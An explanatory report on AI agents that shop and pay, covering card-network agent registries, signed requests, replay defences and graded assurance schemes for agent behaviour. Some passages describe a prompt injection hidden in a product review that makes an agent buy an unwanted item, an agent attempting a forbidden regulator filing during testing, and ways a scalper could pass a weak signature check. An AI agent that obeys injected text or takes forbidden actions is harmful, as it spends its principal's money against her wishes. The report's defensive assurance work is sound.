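# Assurance levels for AI agents and their use in deciding which agents may trade and pay

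## Agents, payments and what a certificate can say

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing an order or sending a payment, for a person or firm. Most agents today consist of a large language model, which plans the steps, and software that turns the plan into clicks, messages and payments. Buying and selling in which an agent does part of the work is usually called agentic commerce. In a September 2026 speech, Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, divided it into two kinds (Daly, *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*, 2026). In agent-assisted buying, the agent finds products, and the buyer decides and pays. In agent-delegated buying, the buyer authorizes the agent to shop and pay alone, within limits. Delegated buying is still rare. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, sees people adopting AI for shopping but not yet for paying (PYMNTS, *Visa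 CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026).

Merchants, card networks and regulators are working out which agents to let in and what each may do. One proposal is to certify agents. Whether a certificate would help depends on what can go wrong in a purchase and who can stop it.

### One purchase, and who can refuse it

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a replacement cartridge for her water filter and spend no more than $60. She is the principal, the person the agent acts for. The agent runs on a rented cloud server and starts the job at 3 a.m.

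The buyer can refuse the purchase before it starts by leaving it out of the agent's instructions, or just before it completes if she has told the agent to ask her first. The agent can also stop the purchase. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the software that runs the model's plan a harness. The harness can hold an action until a person approves it. The model may also abandon the purchase itself, for example because every cartridge costs $70.

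The merchant comes next and is the first outsider. It can block the agent from loading its website, show it a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) or reject it at checkout.

If the merchant takes the order, the payment follows the usual steps for a card, which the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* describes. The merchant sends the amount and the card details to its payment processor, the company that handles its card payments. The processor passes them through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the institution that gave the woman her card. The issuer checks that she has enough money or credit and approves or declines the payment, and the decision goes back to the merchant. The money moves later, in a batch with other sales.

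Each company on that route can stop the payment. The processor can run its own fraud checks. Chase's *Credit card processing* explains that the network can decline the payment before the issuer sees the request. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, an issuer that suspects fraud will decline the payment and may also put a temporary hold on the card. A hold also blocks the woman's next purchase, even if she makes it herself. Some networks have fewer steps. In the three-party system that the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* describes, one company is the network, the merchant's bank and the issuer.

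Up to six parties could therefore say no, and they see different things. The merchant sees how the visitor behaves on its site but not how the woman usually spends. The issuer sees her usual spending, but an ordinary card request contains an amount and a card number, not what she asked for. If the agent buys the wrong cartridge for $55, every check on the card can pass.

### Why blocking automation no longer works

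Fraud checks at merchants and issuers were developed on the assumption that a legitimate buyer is a person, so they treat signs of a program as warning signs. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments firm FinteqHub, gave the example of a 3 a.m. order from a cloud server in an interview for *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026). A fraud system would flag that order because it lacks the usual traces of a human using a website, though it is routine for an agent running an errand. Waller made the same point about fraud detection in general and said that firms may have to recalibrate it, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026).

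The old test relied on automation being correlated with ticket scalping, scraping and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. Automation did no harm in itself, but the correlation held because few honest shoppers had a program to shop for them. As more honest shoppers get such programs, the correlation weakens and the test starts to turn them away.

A false decline, the refusal of a legitimate transaction, has always cost merchants sales. When an agent places the order, a false decline is also harder to notice. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that the customer may never see a checkout screen or learn why the order failed.

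Merchants can't simply drop the test, though. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* compares blocking all agents to blocking mobile browsers in 2010. Mastercard earns money when purchases go through, so it has a reason to favor letting agents in. But the guide concedes that a merchant cannot tell an honest customer's agent from a malicious one running the same open-source software, and that scalpers have these tools too.

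Mastercard's advice is to let agents browse freely and to add friction at checkout according to what the merchant knows:

- Agents registered with a card network's scheme get a streamlined checkout.
- Agents from a known operator but without a network credential, such as ChatGPT's agent mode, get the normal checkout with payment authentication.
- Agents that people run on their own devices, and that identify themselves, get standard friction and some monitoring.
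- Anonymous agents get rate limits and more checks, for example a text message to confirm the order or a cap on its value.
- Scrapers, scalpers and the like get blocked.

The categories down to anonymous agents depend on how much the merchant knows about who is behind the agent. Only the blocking of scrapers and scalpers depends on what an agent has done. This is a reasonable policy for a merchant, but knowing who is behind an agent does not establish how it will behave. The word "trusted" can refer to identity, behavior or several other things.

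### Five questions

A platform, meaning any marketplace, merchant site, processor or network that can let an agent in or keep it out, might want to know:

- Who runs this agent?
- Whom does it act for?
- What was it authorised to do?
- How is it likely to behave?
- Is the software now running the same software that someone assessed?

Payment firms call checks on an agent's identity, operator and authority "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. These checks cover the top of the list. To establish who runs an agent, Visa's scheme uses cryptographic signatures that confirm the agent is authentic (Atlanta Fed, *Big firms bet on agentic artificial intelligence in payments*, 2025). But one operator may serve millions of people, so knowing the operator doesn't identify the woman with the water filter. To identify her, the merchant can read a user identifier sent with the request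 or make her sign in to an account.

An agent can belong to a known company and act for a known customer but still lack authority to buy anything, because the customer never asked it to. Waller regards the real change in payments as the need to show that the agent may pay for the buyer, when it used to be enough to show that the buyer may pay. The usual evidence is a mandate, a signed record of what the principal has allowed and within what limits. Daly describes a trial in which Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan, verified the identity and authority of an agent belonging to the card company Hyundai Card and compared its request for a currency trade with a mandate. Kinexys could then execute the trade, refuse it or send it to a person.

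Confirming that the operator, the customer and the mandate are genuine doesn't settle how the agent is likely to behave. The agent may misread a product page and order the wrong cartridge. It may also encounter a prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is repeated success, and they note that small changes in the wording of an instruction can disrupt a language model's performance. Evidence about behaviour therefore has to come from tests or from a record of past conduct.

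Test results apply only to the configuration tested, but an operator can swap the model, rewrite the harness or connect new tools without changing the agent's name. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses a particular deployment, identified by its model and version, harness, list of tools, credentials, environment, accountable person and date. A certificate for the product as a whole would cover both an agent with read-only access in a test environment and the same product with live credentials, which the paper argues are different risks.

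### Signatures, attestations and certificates

Many of these answers reach a platform as public-key signatures. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it hands out. It combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the message. Without the private key nobody can, in practice, produce a signature that passes, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. So a merchant can confirm that a request came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody altered it on the way. If the signed request includes the time, the merchant can also reject a copy that a thief sends later. The check doesn't show whose key it is, so the merchant also needs a registry, a list of approved agents and their public keys kept by a body it trusts. The check also doesn't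 show that the signer is honest or competent, or that nobody has stolen the key.

An attestation is a signed statement about an agent, such as who runs it or which version it is, that a relying party can check. A relying party is anyone who acts on a credential issued by someone else, like the merchant in the example. In hardware attestation, a computer's processor signs a statement about the software it is running, which helps show whether it is the software that was assessed.

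A certification is an assessor's decision that an agent or its operator meets a stated standard. An attestation can be true without giving any reason to trust the agent. For example, it may accurately state that the agent is version 2.1 and that the company running it was founded last week. A certification adds a judgement, which is about as trustworthy as the standard and the assessor behind it.

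### Risk tier and assurance level

Certificates for agents often come with a grade that is easy to misread. A risk tier measures how much harm an agent could do in a given use, while an assurance level measures how strong and independent the evidence behind a claim is.

Suppose a bank has two agents. The wire agent drafts wire transfers, and a clerk releases each one with a click. Wires are hard to reverse, and a clerk who clicks a hundred times a day may stop reading, so this agent belongs in a high risk tier even though a person approves every transfer. If the only evidence about it is the bank's own description of its setup, it would earn the lowest of the three levels in the Agent Reliability Profile, the draft scheme that Hsu and colleagues propose, because nobody has tested it. The research agent reads public company filings and answers questions about them, but can't write to any system.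 If an independent firm has tested it thoroughly in the bank's own environment, it would earn the highest level.

The wire agent is then high-risk with weak evidence, and the research agent is low-risk with strong evidence. Hsu and colleagues similarly say that, judged by its actions alone, even a fully autonomous read-only agent carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire for one-click approval. Access to sensitive data can raise a read-only agent's risk considerably. A merchant or customer who saw only "Level 3" on the research agent and "Level 1" on the wire agent might conclude that the research agent is more powerful or has been cleared for more, but neither conclusion follows. A high risk tier is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't mean that anyone has supplied it.

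### Two older graded schemes

Graded assurance is much older than AI agents, and two established schemes show what a level can and can't tell a relying party.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines for checking that someone who applies for an online service is a particular real person. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63A (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), defines three identity assurance levels (IALs). At IAL1, the service checks details such as name and date of birth against credible sources and takes steps to link them to the applicant, who can complete the process from home. IAL2 requires more evidence and a stricter check that the applicant is its rightful owner. IAL3 requires an on-site session with a trained representative and at least one biometric, such as a facial image.

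Each higher level makes it harder to pass as someone else. IAL1 defends against mass automated enrolment and invented identities. IAL2 adds protection against targeted attacks with stolen or crudely forged documents, and IAL3 against expert forgery and more advanced social engineering. The levels don't assess conduct, so a man with a long record of card fraud can reach IAL3 if he is who he claims to be. The guidelines cover only natural persons, so an agent cannot hold one of these levels, although its principal can. Digital Government Hub's *NIST Digital Identity Guidelines* lists separate scales for authentication, which concerns whether the person logging in is the one who enrolled, and for federation, which concerns how one service passes that result to another.

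The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, is closer to the case of agents because it deals with software. It sets out seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". The evaluator works from a security target, a document that lists the security functions the product claims to have. At EAL1 the evaluator can test the product against its specification without the developer's help. From EAL2 the developer provides design information and test results, and from EAL4 the evaluator also examines the implementation. EAL5 requires semi-formal descriptions of the design, and EAL6 requires a formal model of selected security policies. At EAL7 the evaluator independently confirms all of the developer's tests, while lower levels require only a selection. The product must also withstand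 stronger attackers at higher levels, from "basic" at EAL2 and EAL3 to "high" at EAL6 and EAL7.

Here, a higher level means a more rigorous, broader and deeper examination. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) warns that a product with a higher level may be no more secure than one with a lower level, because their security targets may list different functions. For example, a product that claims to do only one small thing can earn EAL6 while a more protective product stops at EAL2. The standard also recommends levels according to risk, with EAL1 where threats do not seem serious and EAL7 for extremely high-risk situations.

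The Common Criteria seem a poor fit for agents in two ways. EAL7 is practical only for products whose security functions are narrow enough for extensive formal analysis, and a shopping agent that reads whatever web page it lands on is nearly the opposite. The standard also separates establishing assurance during an evaluation from maintaining it while the product is in use, and an agent whose operator changes the model every few months would need a great deal of maintenance. The standard does not cover what a principal authorised on a given day.

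### Four views

People who agree on all this still disagree about what platforms should do. Supporters of registries want platforms to admit only agents listed by a body the platform trusts, so that there is always a named operator to hold responsible or remove from the list. Others want platforms to grade the evidence of an agent's behaviour by its strength and independence, and to allow more to agents with better evidence. A third group would limit the transaction, and let in almost any agent as long as each payment stays within what the principal signed for. The most permissive view is that users should choose their own agents and merchants should treat those agents much as they treat users' browsers.

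## The case for admitting only agents listed in a trusted registry

Card networks and the firms that deliver and filter web traffic for merchants are the strongest supporters of a registry. They argue that a merchant working alone can find out little about the agents that visit. A small shop may get visits from hundreds of agents, and nobody there has time to investigate the companies behind them. A card network could investigate each company once and let every merchant use the result.

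### Why merchants would want a shared list

If 10,000 merchants each vetted the same 1,000 agents, they would carry out ten million reviews, nearly all of them duplicates. With a shared registry, the operator would carry out 1,000 reviews and the merchants would look up the results. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, makes a similar argument about software in *From bot to buyer* (2025). More than 175 million locations accept Visa cards, and they can't each build a custom connection to every new AI platform, so he argues that agents need a standard way to identify themselves.

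A signed listing would also replace evidence that is easy to fake. Websites have usually recognised programs by their IP address and their user agent string, a label that a program uses to describe itself. A program can fake both, as Lohe and Allen note in *Securing agentic commerce*, written for Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for websites. Even an honest agent's address is of little use, because agents run on cloud machines whose addresses change frequently, as Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce* explains. An impostor would need the private key to fake a signature.

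Forestell reports that transactions initiated by malicious bots rose by 25% in six months, and by 40% in the United States. The figures come from Visa's own threat report, and Visa would run the registry it recommends. But whatever the exact rate, merchants can neither block every program nor admit them all. With a registry, they wouldn't have to study each program to tell shoppers' agents from bots that test stolen card numbers.

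Cloudflare planned to offer a setting for site owners who want to keep out most automated traffic without losing sales. As Lohe and Allen describe it, the setting would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass the site's other bot filters.

### How an agent gets onto Visa's list

Visa and Cloudflare developed the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa launched on 14 October 2025 (Visa, 2025). The protocol sets out how an approved agent identifies itself to a merchant's website and what other information it may send.

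Visa requires approval before registration. The agent's developer must first join Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for purchases by agents. It must also join the services that supply card tokens, which stand in for card numbers, and passkeys, which cardholders use to confirm their identity on their own devices. The developer then registers with the Visa Agent Registry Service. Visa itself uses that entry to check the agent's signature when the agent asks for payment credentials.

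The developer works through three environments, called sandbox, certification and production. The first two contain only test data, and Visa must approve each move to the next. Connecting to the sandbox alone takes about ten business days.

A company can also enrol its agent through an intermediary, which Visa calls an agent enabler. The enabler holds the account with Visa's token service and manages onboarding and certification for the agent companies that enrol through it. This should make it easier for small companies to enrol, but Visa may then know some agents mainly through what the enabler submits.

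The agent also needs a key to sign with. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that each approved agent receives one. In the process that Mastercard sets out for the card networks' schemes, the agent's side creates the key pair and registers only the public key. This is safer because the network never holds the private key and so can't leak it.

### What the networks ask of applicants

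In October 2025 Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told VentureBeat that approved agents meet Visa's standards for trust and reliability. He did not give the criteria or say whether Visa charges for approval.

Visa's developer documentation lists what an enabler must submit about a company it enrols: a legal name, a public website, a city and country, a contact email, and either a business identifier such as a tax number or the details of the company's relationship with a merchant bank. A street address and a named contact are optional. None of this information concerns how the agent behaves. The documentation also mentions certification programmes and security requirements, which may cover behaviour, but it doesn't describe them in detail.

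Mastercard has a similar gate. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explains that Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they may transact on its network. Pablo Fourez is the company's chief digital officer. Mastercard's guide for merchants goes further and lists what it says certification by Mastercard, Visa or American Express verifies:

- The agent confirms the consumer's identity and gets explicit authorisation before it starts a purchase.
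- It pays with tokens and never sees or stores the real card number.
- It records and transmits exactly what the consumer asked for, including quantities and constraints.
- It follows privacy law and the network's rules on data.

Most of this list concerns security procedures. The requirement to record the request accurately comes closest to a standard of behaviour, but an agent could record "one cartridge, under $60" correctly and still order the wrong cartridge. The guide also gives no test method or pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether certification involves many trial purchases or only a questionnaire. Mastercard's *Quick Start Guide* for Agent Pay, its agent programme, has appeared online as an unfilled template, with a note for the writer to outline the onboarding requirements. Applicants may well receive detailed rules that the public doesn't see.

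American Express launched its developer kit, Agentic Commerce Experiences, in April 2026. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, cardholders use the Amex app to link their card to particular agents and to review what those agents are about to buy. American Express also covers cardholders against losses from errors by registered agents. Because it bears those losses, there is some reason to expect it to be careful about which agents it registers.

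### One signed request

Once enrolled, the agent signs the requests it sends to merchants' websites, using a standard called HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421). Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, specifies how bots and agents should use these signatures. According to Mastercard, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, chartered a working group on Web Bot Auth that October.

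Lohe and Allen print a sample request from a shopping agent that wants to load a page at www.example.com. After the usual lines naming the page and the site, it has these fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed parts | @authority, @path | Lists what the signature covers: the site's address and the page |
| created | 1735689600 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here midnight on 1 January 2025, UTC) |
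| expires | 1735693200 | Time after which the signature is invalid (here one hour later) |
| keyid | begins "poqkLG" | Identifies the public key to check against |
| alg | Ed25519 | Names the signature method |
| nonce | a long random string | Marks this request as different from every other |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Shows which scheme the agent is using and, under Visa's, whether it is browsing or paying |
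| Signature | begins "jdq0Sq" | The signature itself |

Two of these values, the tag and the expiry time, would fail in a real Visa request. The tag should be agent-browser-auth for browsing or agent-payer-auth for paying. Mastercard tells merchants to reject any signature from a card network's scheme that is valid for more than eight minutes. If the woman's agent paid for her cartridge at 3:00 a.m., its request would carry the agent-payer-auth tag and a signature that expired by 3:08.

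The agent's software puts the listed parts and the other fields into one block of text and signs it with the private key. The merchant's side rebuilds that text from the request it receives and checks it against the signature. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* calls rebuilding the text the merchant's primary task. The text includes the times, so a thief can't extend the expiry from 3:08 to 4:08 without invalidating the signature. The sample signature does not cover the contents of an order form, so the buyer's identity and payment details need their own signatures.

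Most merchants would leave the checking to a company like Cloudflare, which handles the request before it reaches the shop. Cloudflare confirms that the signature fields are present and uses the keyid to find the public key, in its own memory or in the directory that Visa or Mastercard hosts for its registered agents. It then checks the times, the nonce and the tag, rebuilds the text and verifies the signature.

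A request can include a field that points to the directory holding its key. ChatGPT's agent mode points to chatgpt.com, where OpenAI publishes its own keys, and anyone who owns a domain could do the same. A valid signature alone shows only that the request came from whoever controls that directory. The checker must therefore accept a request with Visa's tag only if its key comes from Visa's directory. Otherwise a scalper could tag a request "agent-payer-auth", sign it with a self-generated key and pass the check.

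### What happens to a copied request

A thief who can't forge a signature might copy a valid request and send it again. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) describes signatures that are each tied to one website and one page, expire after a set time, and can be used only once. If the thief sends the copy to another shop, the site's address won't match the signed text.

A copy sent to the same page at 3:05 would still have a valid signature, so the merchant also checks the nonce. It keeps a list of the nonces it has seen in the past eight minutes and refuses any repeats. It has to remember nonces for at least as long as the longest-lasting signature it accepts. If signatures lasted an hour and the merchant remembered nonces for only eight minutes, a copy sent after twenty minutes would pass.

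Mastercard's own examples show how easily a merchant could get this wrong. The ChatGPT request it reproduces is valid for an hour, and the sample code for checking that request doesn't check the nonce. A merchant that used the code unchanged would accept copies of the request until the hour was up. The sample code for agents certified by a card network would turn away honest agents, because it accepts Visa's two tags but rejects Mastercard's own. These mistakes are in the examples rather than the design, and a merchant that relies on a large web infrastructure company is less likely to make them. Checks of this kind don't help if the thief has the private key.

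### Intent, customer and payment

Visa's launch announcement names three kinds of information that an approved agent can send: its intent, recognition of the consumer, and payment information.

The signature expresses intent only through a tag, from which the merchant can learn whether the agent is browsing or paying, but not that the woman wanted a cartridge for a particular filter. Mastercard's tag, Agent-pay-auth, contains even less information because it is the same for browsing and checkout.

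Consumer recognition lets the merchant connect the agent to a customer. Mastercard's account of Visa's scheme describes a block of data that contains an identity token issued by Visa and may also include device details, a location or a loyalty number. The agent signs this block with the same key as the request and repeats the request's nonce inside it. The merchant rejects the block if the nonces differ, which stops a thief from attaching one customer's identity to another request. Once the merchant has also confirmed that the token is current and comes from Visa, it can find the customer's account and apply the member price. If the consumer consents, Visa also lets the agent pass on an email address or phone number.

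The agent can also include payment data, usually an agentic token, which is a substitute card number issued for an agent to use. Fourez describes a token that fits the card field on an ordinary checkout form, so the merchant doesn't have to rebuild its checkout. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* tells merchants who receive the data separately to check its signature, its nonce and a hash of the credential. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, so a mismatch would show that someone had swapped the credential.

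### Allow, limit, challenge or block

Mastercard recommends that merchants give full access to an agent with a valid signature. In 3-D Secure, a card issuer may ask the cardholder to confirm an online payment, for example with a one-time code. An agent generally can't complete that step, so Mastercard also advises merchants to skip it for verified agents or ignore the failure, reasoning that a certified agent has already authenticated the cardholder. Mastercard tells merchants to keep their other fraud controls, but giving up a check on the buyer because a network vouches for the agent is still a large concession.

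If a request has no signature from a card network's scheme, Mastercard advises merchants to apply their normal policy for bots. They can block the request, challenge it, limit what the agent may spend, or let it through and keep a record. If a request has such a signature but fails a check, Mastercard advises blocking it. An honest agent may not belong to any scheme, whereas an expired or repeated signature suggests that someone has copied the request. It could also mean that a server's clock is wrong, so merchants would benefit from reviewing the requests they block.

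Mastercard's statements differ on how strict to be. In 2025 Fourez described the framework as a way for merchants to accept approved agents "while blocking untrusted traffic". Mastercard's later playbook, which describes a graded checkout, warns against blocking the agents that people run on their own devices. These agents carry no network credentials. Mastercard now treats the registry as a way to give listed agents faster access, while leaving ordinary access open to others.

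The later advice seems right for most shops. A strict list makes more sense for a merchant that scalpers target, such as a ticket seller during a big sale, because one wrongly admitted bot can take hundreds of seats. A seller of filter cartridges risks less by admitting an unknown agent and would lose a sale each time it turned away a legitimate one.

### Several registries

The card networks have largely agreed on how an agent signs its requests. Visa and Mastercard both build on Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was working with American Express to do the same. But Visa and Mastercard each keep their own directory, so approval by one network doesn't carry over to the other. In *Agentic commerce needs a trust layer no one owns*, Harsh Mehta, who runs AI partnerships at the payment processor Worldpay (now part of Global Payments), complains that merchants end up reconciling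 a growing number of private allowlists. He would prefer something like HTTPS, the open standard for secure web connections, which works the same way for a global bank and a corner shop.

In September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on a shared "know your agent" framework. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that the framework should make it easier for card networks, digital wallets, agent platforms and marketplaces to enrol and identify agents across networks. Each company had already launched its own protocol, and Ant says the framework will work towards common principles. Those principles may fall well short of a common list, because two networks could agree on what to ask an applicant and still reach different decisions about the same agent.

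NIST has made agent identity part of its AI Agent Standards Initiative. A public standard could help merchants read credentials from any registry, but the registries would still decide which agents to list.

Mehta thinks even a shared list would leave out important information about how an agent has behaved elsewhere. He imagines an agent that has placed legitimate orders with 500 merchants. At the 501st, it reads a review containing a hidden instruction and orders an item the shopper doesn't want. The card token is valid and the basket looks ordinary. The only clue is that the agent has departed from its usual pattern, which the merchant has never seen. Worldpay therefore scores agents' behaviour across all the merchants it serves.

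Registration supports scoring because a registered key gives an agent's history a stable name to attach to. But a popular agent may sign for millions of shoppers with the same key. A purchase that is odd for one shopper may look normal for the agent as a whole, so the agent's score could miss the case Mehta describes. He gives no figures for how often Worldpay's scores catch a manipulated agent. Worldpay also sells payment services to merchants, so it has a commercial reason to argue that a single shop can't judge an agent alone.

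### How many agents have enrolled

When it launched the protocol, Visa declined to tell VentureBeat how many agents it had approved or how long vetting usually took. It also gave no target for how many merchants would use the protocol by the end of 2026. Mastercard reports that agents have made live purchases in several markets, including Thailand with the card company Krungthai Card and Latin America with the bank Santander. It does not say how many purchases or agents were involved.

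The card networks most often quote Adobe's figure that AI-driven traffic to US retail websites rose by more than 4,700% in the year to July 2025. This growth rate covers visits of every kind, signed or unsigned, so it doesn't show how many agents belong to a registry. VentureBeat also notes that much of the traffic consists of browsing.

Mastercard says that merchants can identify most commercial agents by a Web Bot Auth signature, because major platforms such as ChatGPT have adopted it. But ChatGPT signs with OpenAI's own key and a generic tag, so a merchant that admitted only agents certified by a card network would turn it away. Mastercard also says that agents on people's own devices account for a significant share of agent traffic. Together, these groups could make up much of the demand that merchants hope to capture, so merchants have a practical reason not to rely solely on a network's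 list.

### What a registry entry tells a merchant

A registry entry is most useful for establishing who runs an agent, one of the five questions a platform might ask about it. The network has a company's name and business details on file, and the signature connects the request to a registered key. If the agent causes trouble, the merchant knows which network to complain to, and the network can remove the key from its directory.

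To learn whom the agent acts for, the merchant still needs the consumer identity data, if the agent sends any.

The signature is weaker evidence of what the customer authorised than Visa suggests. Visa says a merchant can use it to verify that the agent has the user's permission, but only the agent signs the request. The merchant is therefore relying on the network's assurance that certified agents ask the customer first. A separate mandate, such as a record made with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, would be better evidence.

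How well approval predicts an agent's behavior depends on what the network tested before approving it, and merchants can't see that from the published criteria. An agent compromised by a prompt injection still signs with its registered key, so its signature is still valid.

The merchant also can't tell whether the agent is still running the software that the network approved, because the key stays the same when the software changes. The sample request includes a version number, MyShoppingAgent/1.1, but it is in the user agent string, which the signature doesn't cover.

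## The case for grading the evidence about how an agent behaves

A merchant that finds an agent in a card network's directory knows where to complain if the agent orders the wrong cartridge, but not how often the agent makes that mistake. Supporters of graded evidence want someone to measure the error rate, and they want the merchant to know who measured it and under what conditions.

At a summit of 34 organisations, MLCommons (2025), a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, asked as a practical exercise which evaluations you would need to see before deciding whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues circulated as a draft in September 2026, is a detailed answer for banks and other financial firms. Michael Hsu used to run the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks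 in the United States, and now co-chairs MLCommons' working group on financial services.

MLCommons gives its reasons in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. AI providers cite their own evaluations and each bank designs its own tests, so risk managers and examiners have little they can compare. Banks' capital ratios, by contrast, follow a standard definition. MLCommons thinks many banks aren't using agents at all because they are unsure how regulators will react. The guidance on model risk that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 doesn't resolve this, because it leaves out generative and agentic AI. A post from the Responsible AI Institute also calls for shared methods of proving that financial agents can operate within defined boundaries.

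MLCommons has a stake in who builds the shared tests, since it recommends that neutral bodies like itself do so. But the complaint that nobody can compare the evidence seems right whoever builds them.

### What a bank claims in a Profile

Nobody can say whether an agent is reliable without knowing what it does and where. Hsu and colleagues therefore ask the bank to make a narrower claim about one deployment. The bank claims that the agent works reliably within an operating boundary:

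S(D) = (T, O, A+, A−, C)

D is the deployment. T is how autonomous it is, O is the setting it works in, A+ and A− are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it.

A tester can try to disprove each part. The claim about autonomy fails if the approval logs show that people approve requests without reviewing them. The claim about the setting fails if the agent keeps operating outside it. The claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow an action outside A+, even if the agent has never taken that action. The claim about controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

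The setting is called the "operational design domain", a term from automated driving, and covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. The draft lists 52 use cases, such as mortgage origination and chargeback processing. None is shopping for a consumer, although according to the draft, experts in other fields could adapt the scheme. An agent should also notice when it has left its setting. For example, an agent that writes market research should refuse an instruction to act on a margin call, which is a demand that an investor put up more money.

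The bank chooses its controls from a catalogue of 55, including spending caps, approval gates, activity logs and a tested kill switch. The Profile records whether those controls exist and work. Singapore's SAFR framework, which covers checks on each action as it happens, is more prescriptive about what the controls should be.

### Autonomy tiers and action classes

The draft defines five autonomy tiers, which differ in the agent's role in the task and in who takes over when the agent can't continue.

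| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to | Summarises an earnings call |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each on a person's command | The person, at any point | Drafts one email to a client |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, while a person approves every material action | The person, at any point | Fills in a loan application and pauses before each write to the bank's systems |
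| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a listed hazard | The person, when the agent asks | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and passes on unfamiliar ones |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |

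A deployment gets the status U, for unprofiled, if nobody has specified its limits or fallback. Under this scheme, the bank should fix that problem or formally accept it.

A shopping agent that pays without asking would belong in T4 if its payment software blocks any charge above $60. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, nothing outside the model enforces it, so the agent doesn't meet the definition of T4.

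The draft also sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Example | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft | Write a memo for a person to use | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to resolve a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a note to a case file | Reversible |
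| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire or execute a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
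| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | Extends what the agent can do |

The classes are coarse for retail payments. A9 covers both a million-dollar wire and a $55 cartridge bought by card, though a cardholder can often dispute the charge. The Profile separately records how reversible the agent's actions are and how many people they affect, which should help a reader tell the two apart.

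Agents working together can also do things that none of them could do alone. If one agent retrieves account details, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, the group can move funds. The paper therefore proposes testing the group as a whole and recording what it can do.

### Floors that a good average can't offset

Before testing starts, the assessor sets floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however well it does otherwise. In one of the draft's examples, an agent reviews alerts about possible money laundering and recommends what to do, but it may not close cases, contact customers or file reports with a regulator. The agent breaches a floor if it even attempts one of these actions, or if it invents facts in its written accounts.

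Suppose this agent handles 990 of 1,000 test alerts correctly but tries to file a report in one of the other ten. Its success rate is 99%, but the bank still can't issue a Profile. An average would not show the attempt, which could matter more than the other nine errors combined.

However, passing every test is weaker evidence than it may look. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in one of every 1,000 tasks on average, it has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of getting through 300 independent tests without an attempt. A tester needs about 300 tests with no failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. The draft calls for repeated runs but lists the number needed as an open question.

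### When a Profile lapses

A Profile is valid for a fixed period, which is one month in both of the draft's full examples. Each Profile also has an invalidation list of changes that void it early or require some retesting. A Profile would ordinarily lapse if the bank put the agent to a new use, allowed it to take a more consequential class of action or removed a critical control. It would also lapse after a change to the model or its harness that could alter the behaviour tested.

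The list is machine-readable, so a bank could automatically compare it with changes to its systems. The draft also mentions a possible stricter rule, under which every Profile would expire after a set number of days unless someone confirmed it with fresh evidence. That would protect against unnoticed changes, but the bank would have to keep renewing Profiles for agents that hadn't changed.

### Asserted, Validated and Verified

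A Profile has the same structure at all three assurance levels, but the evidence behind it differs.

At Level 1, Asserted, software compiles the Profile from the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent, but the Profile can still reveal problems. For example, it records a conflict if the bank's policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's credential allows it to write.

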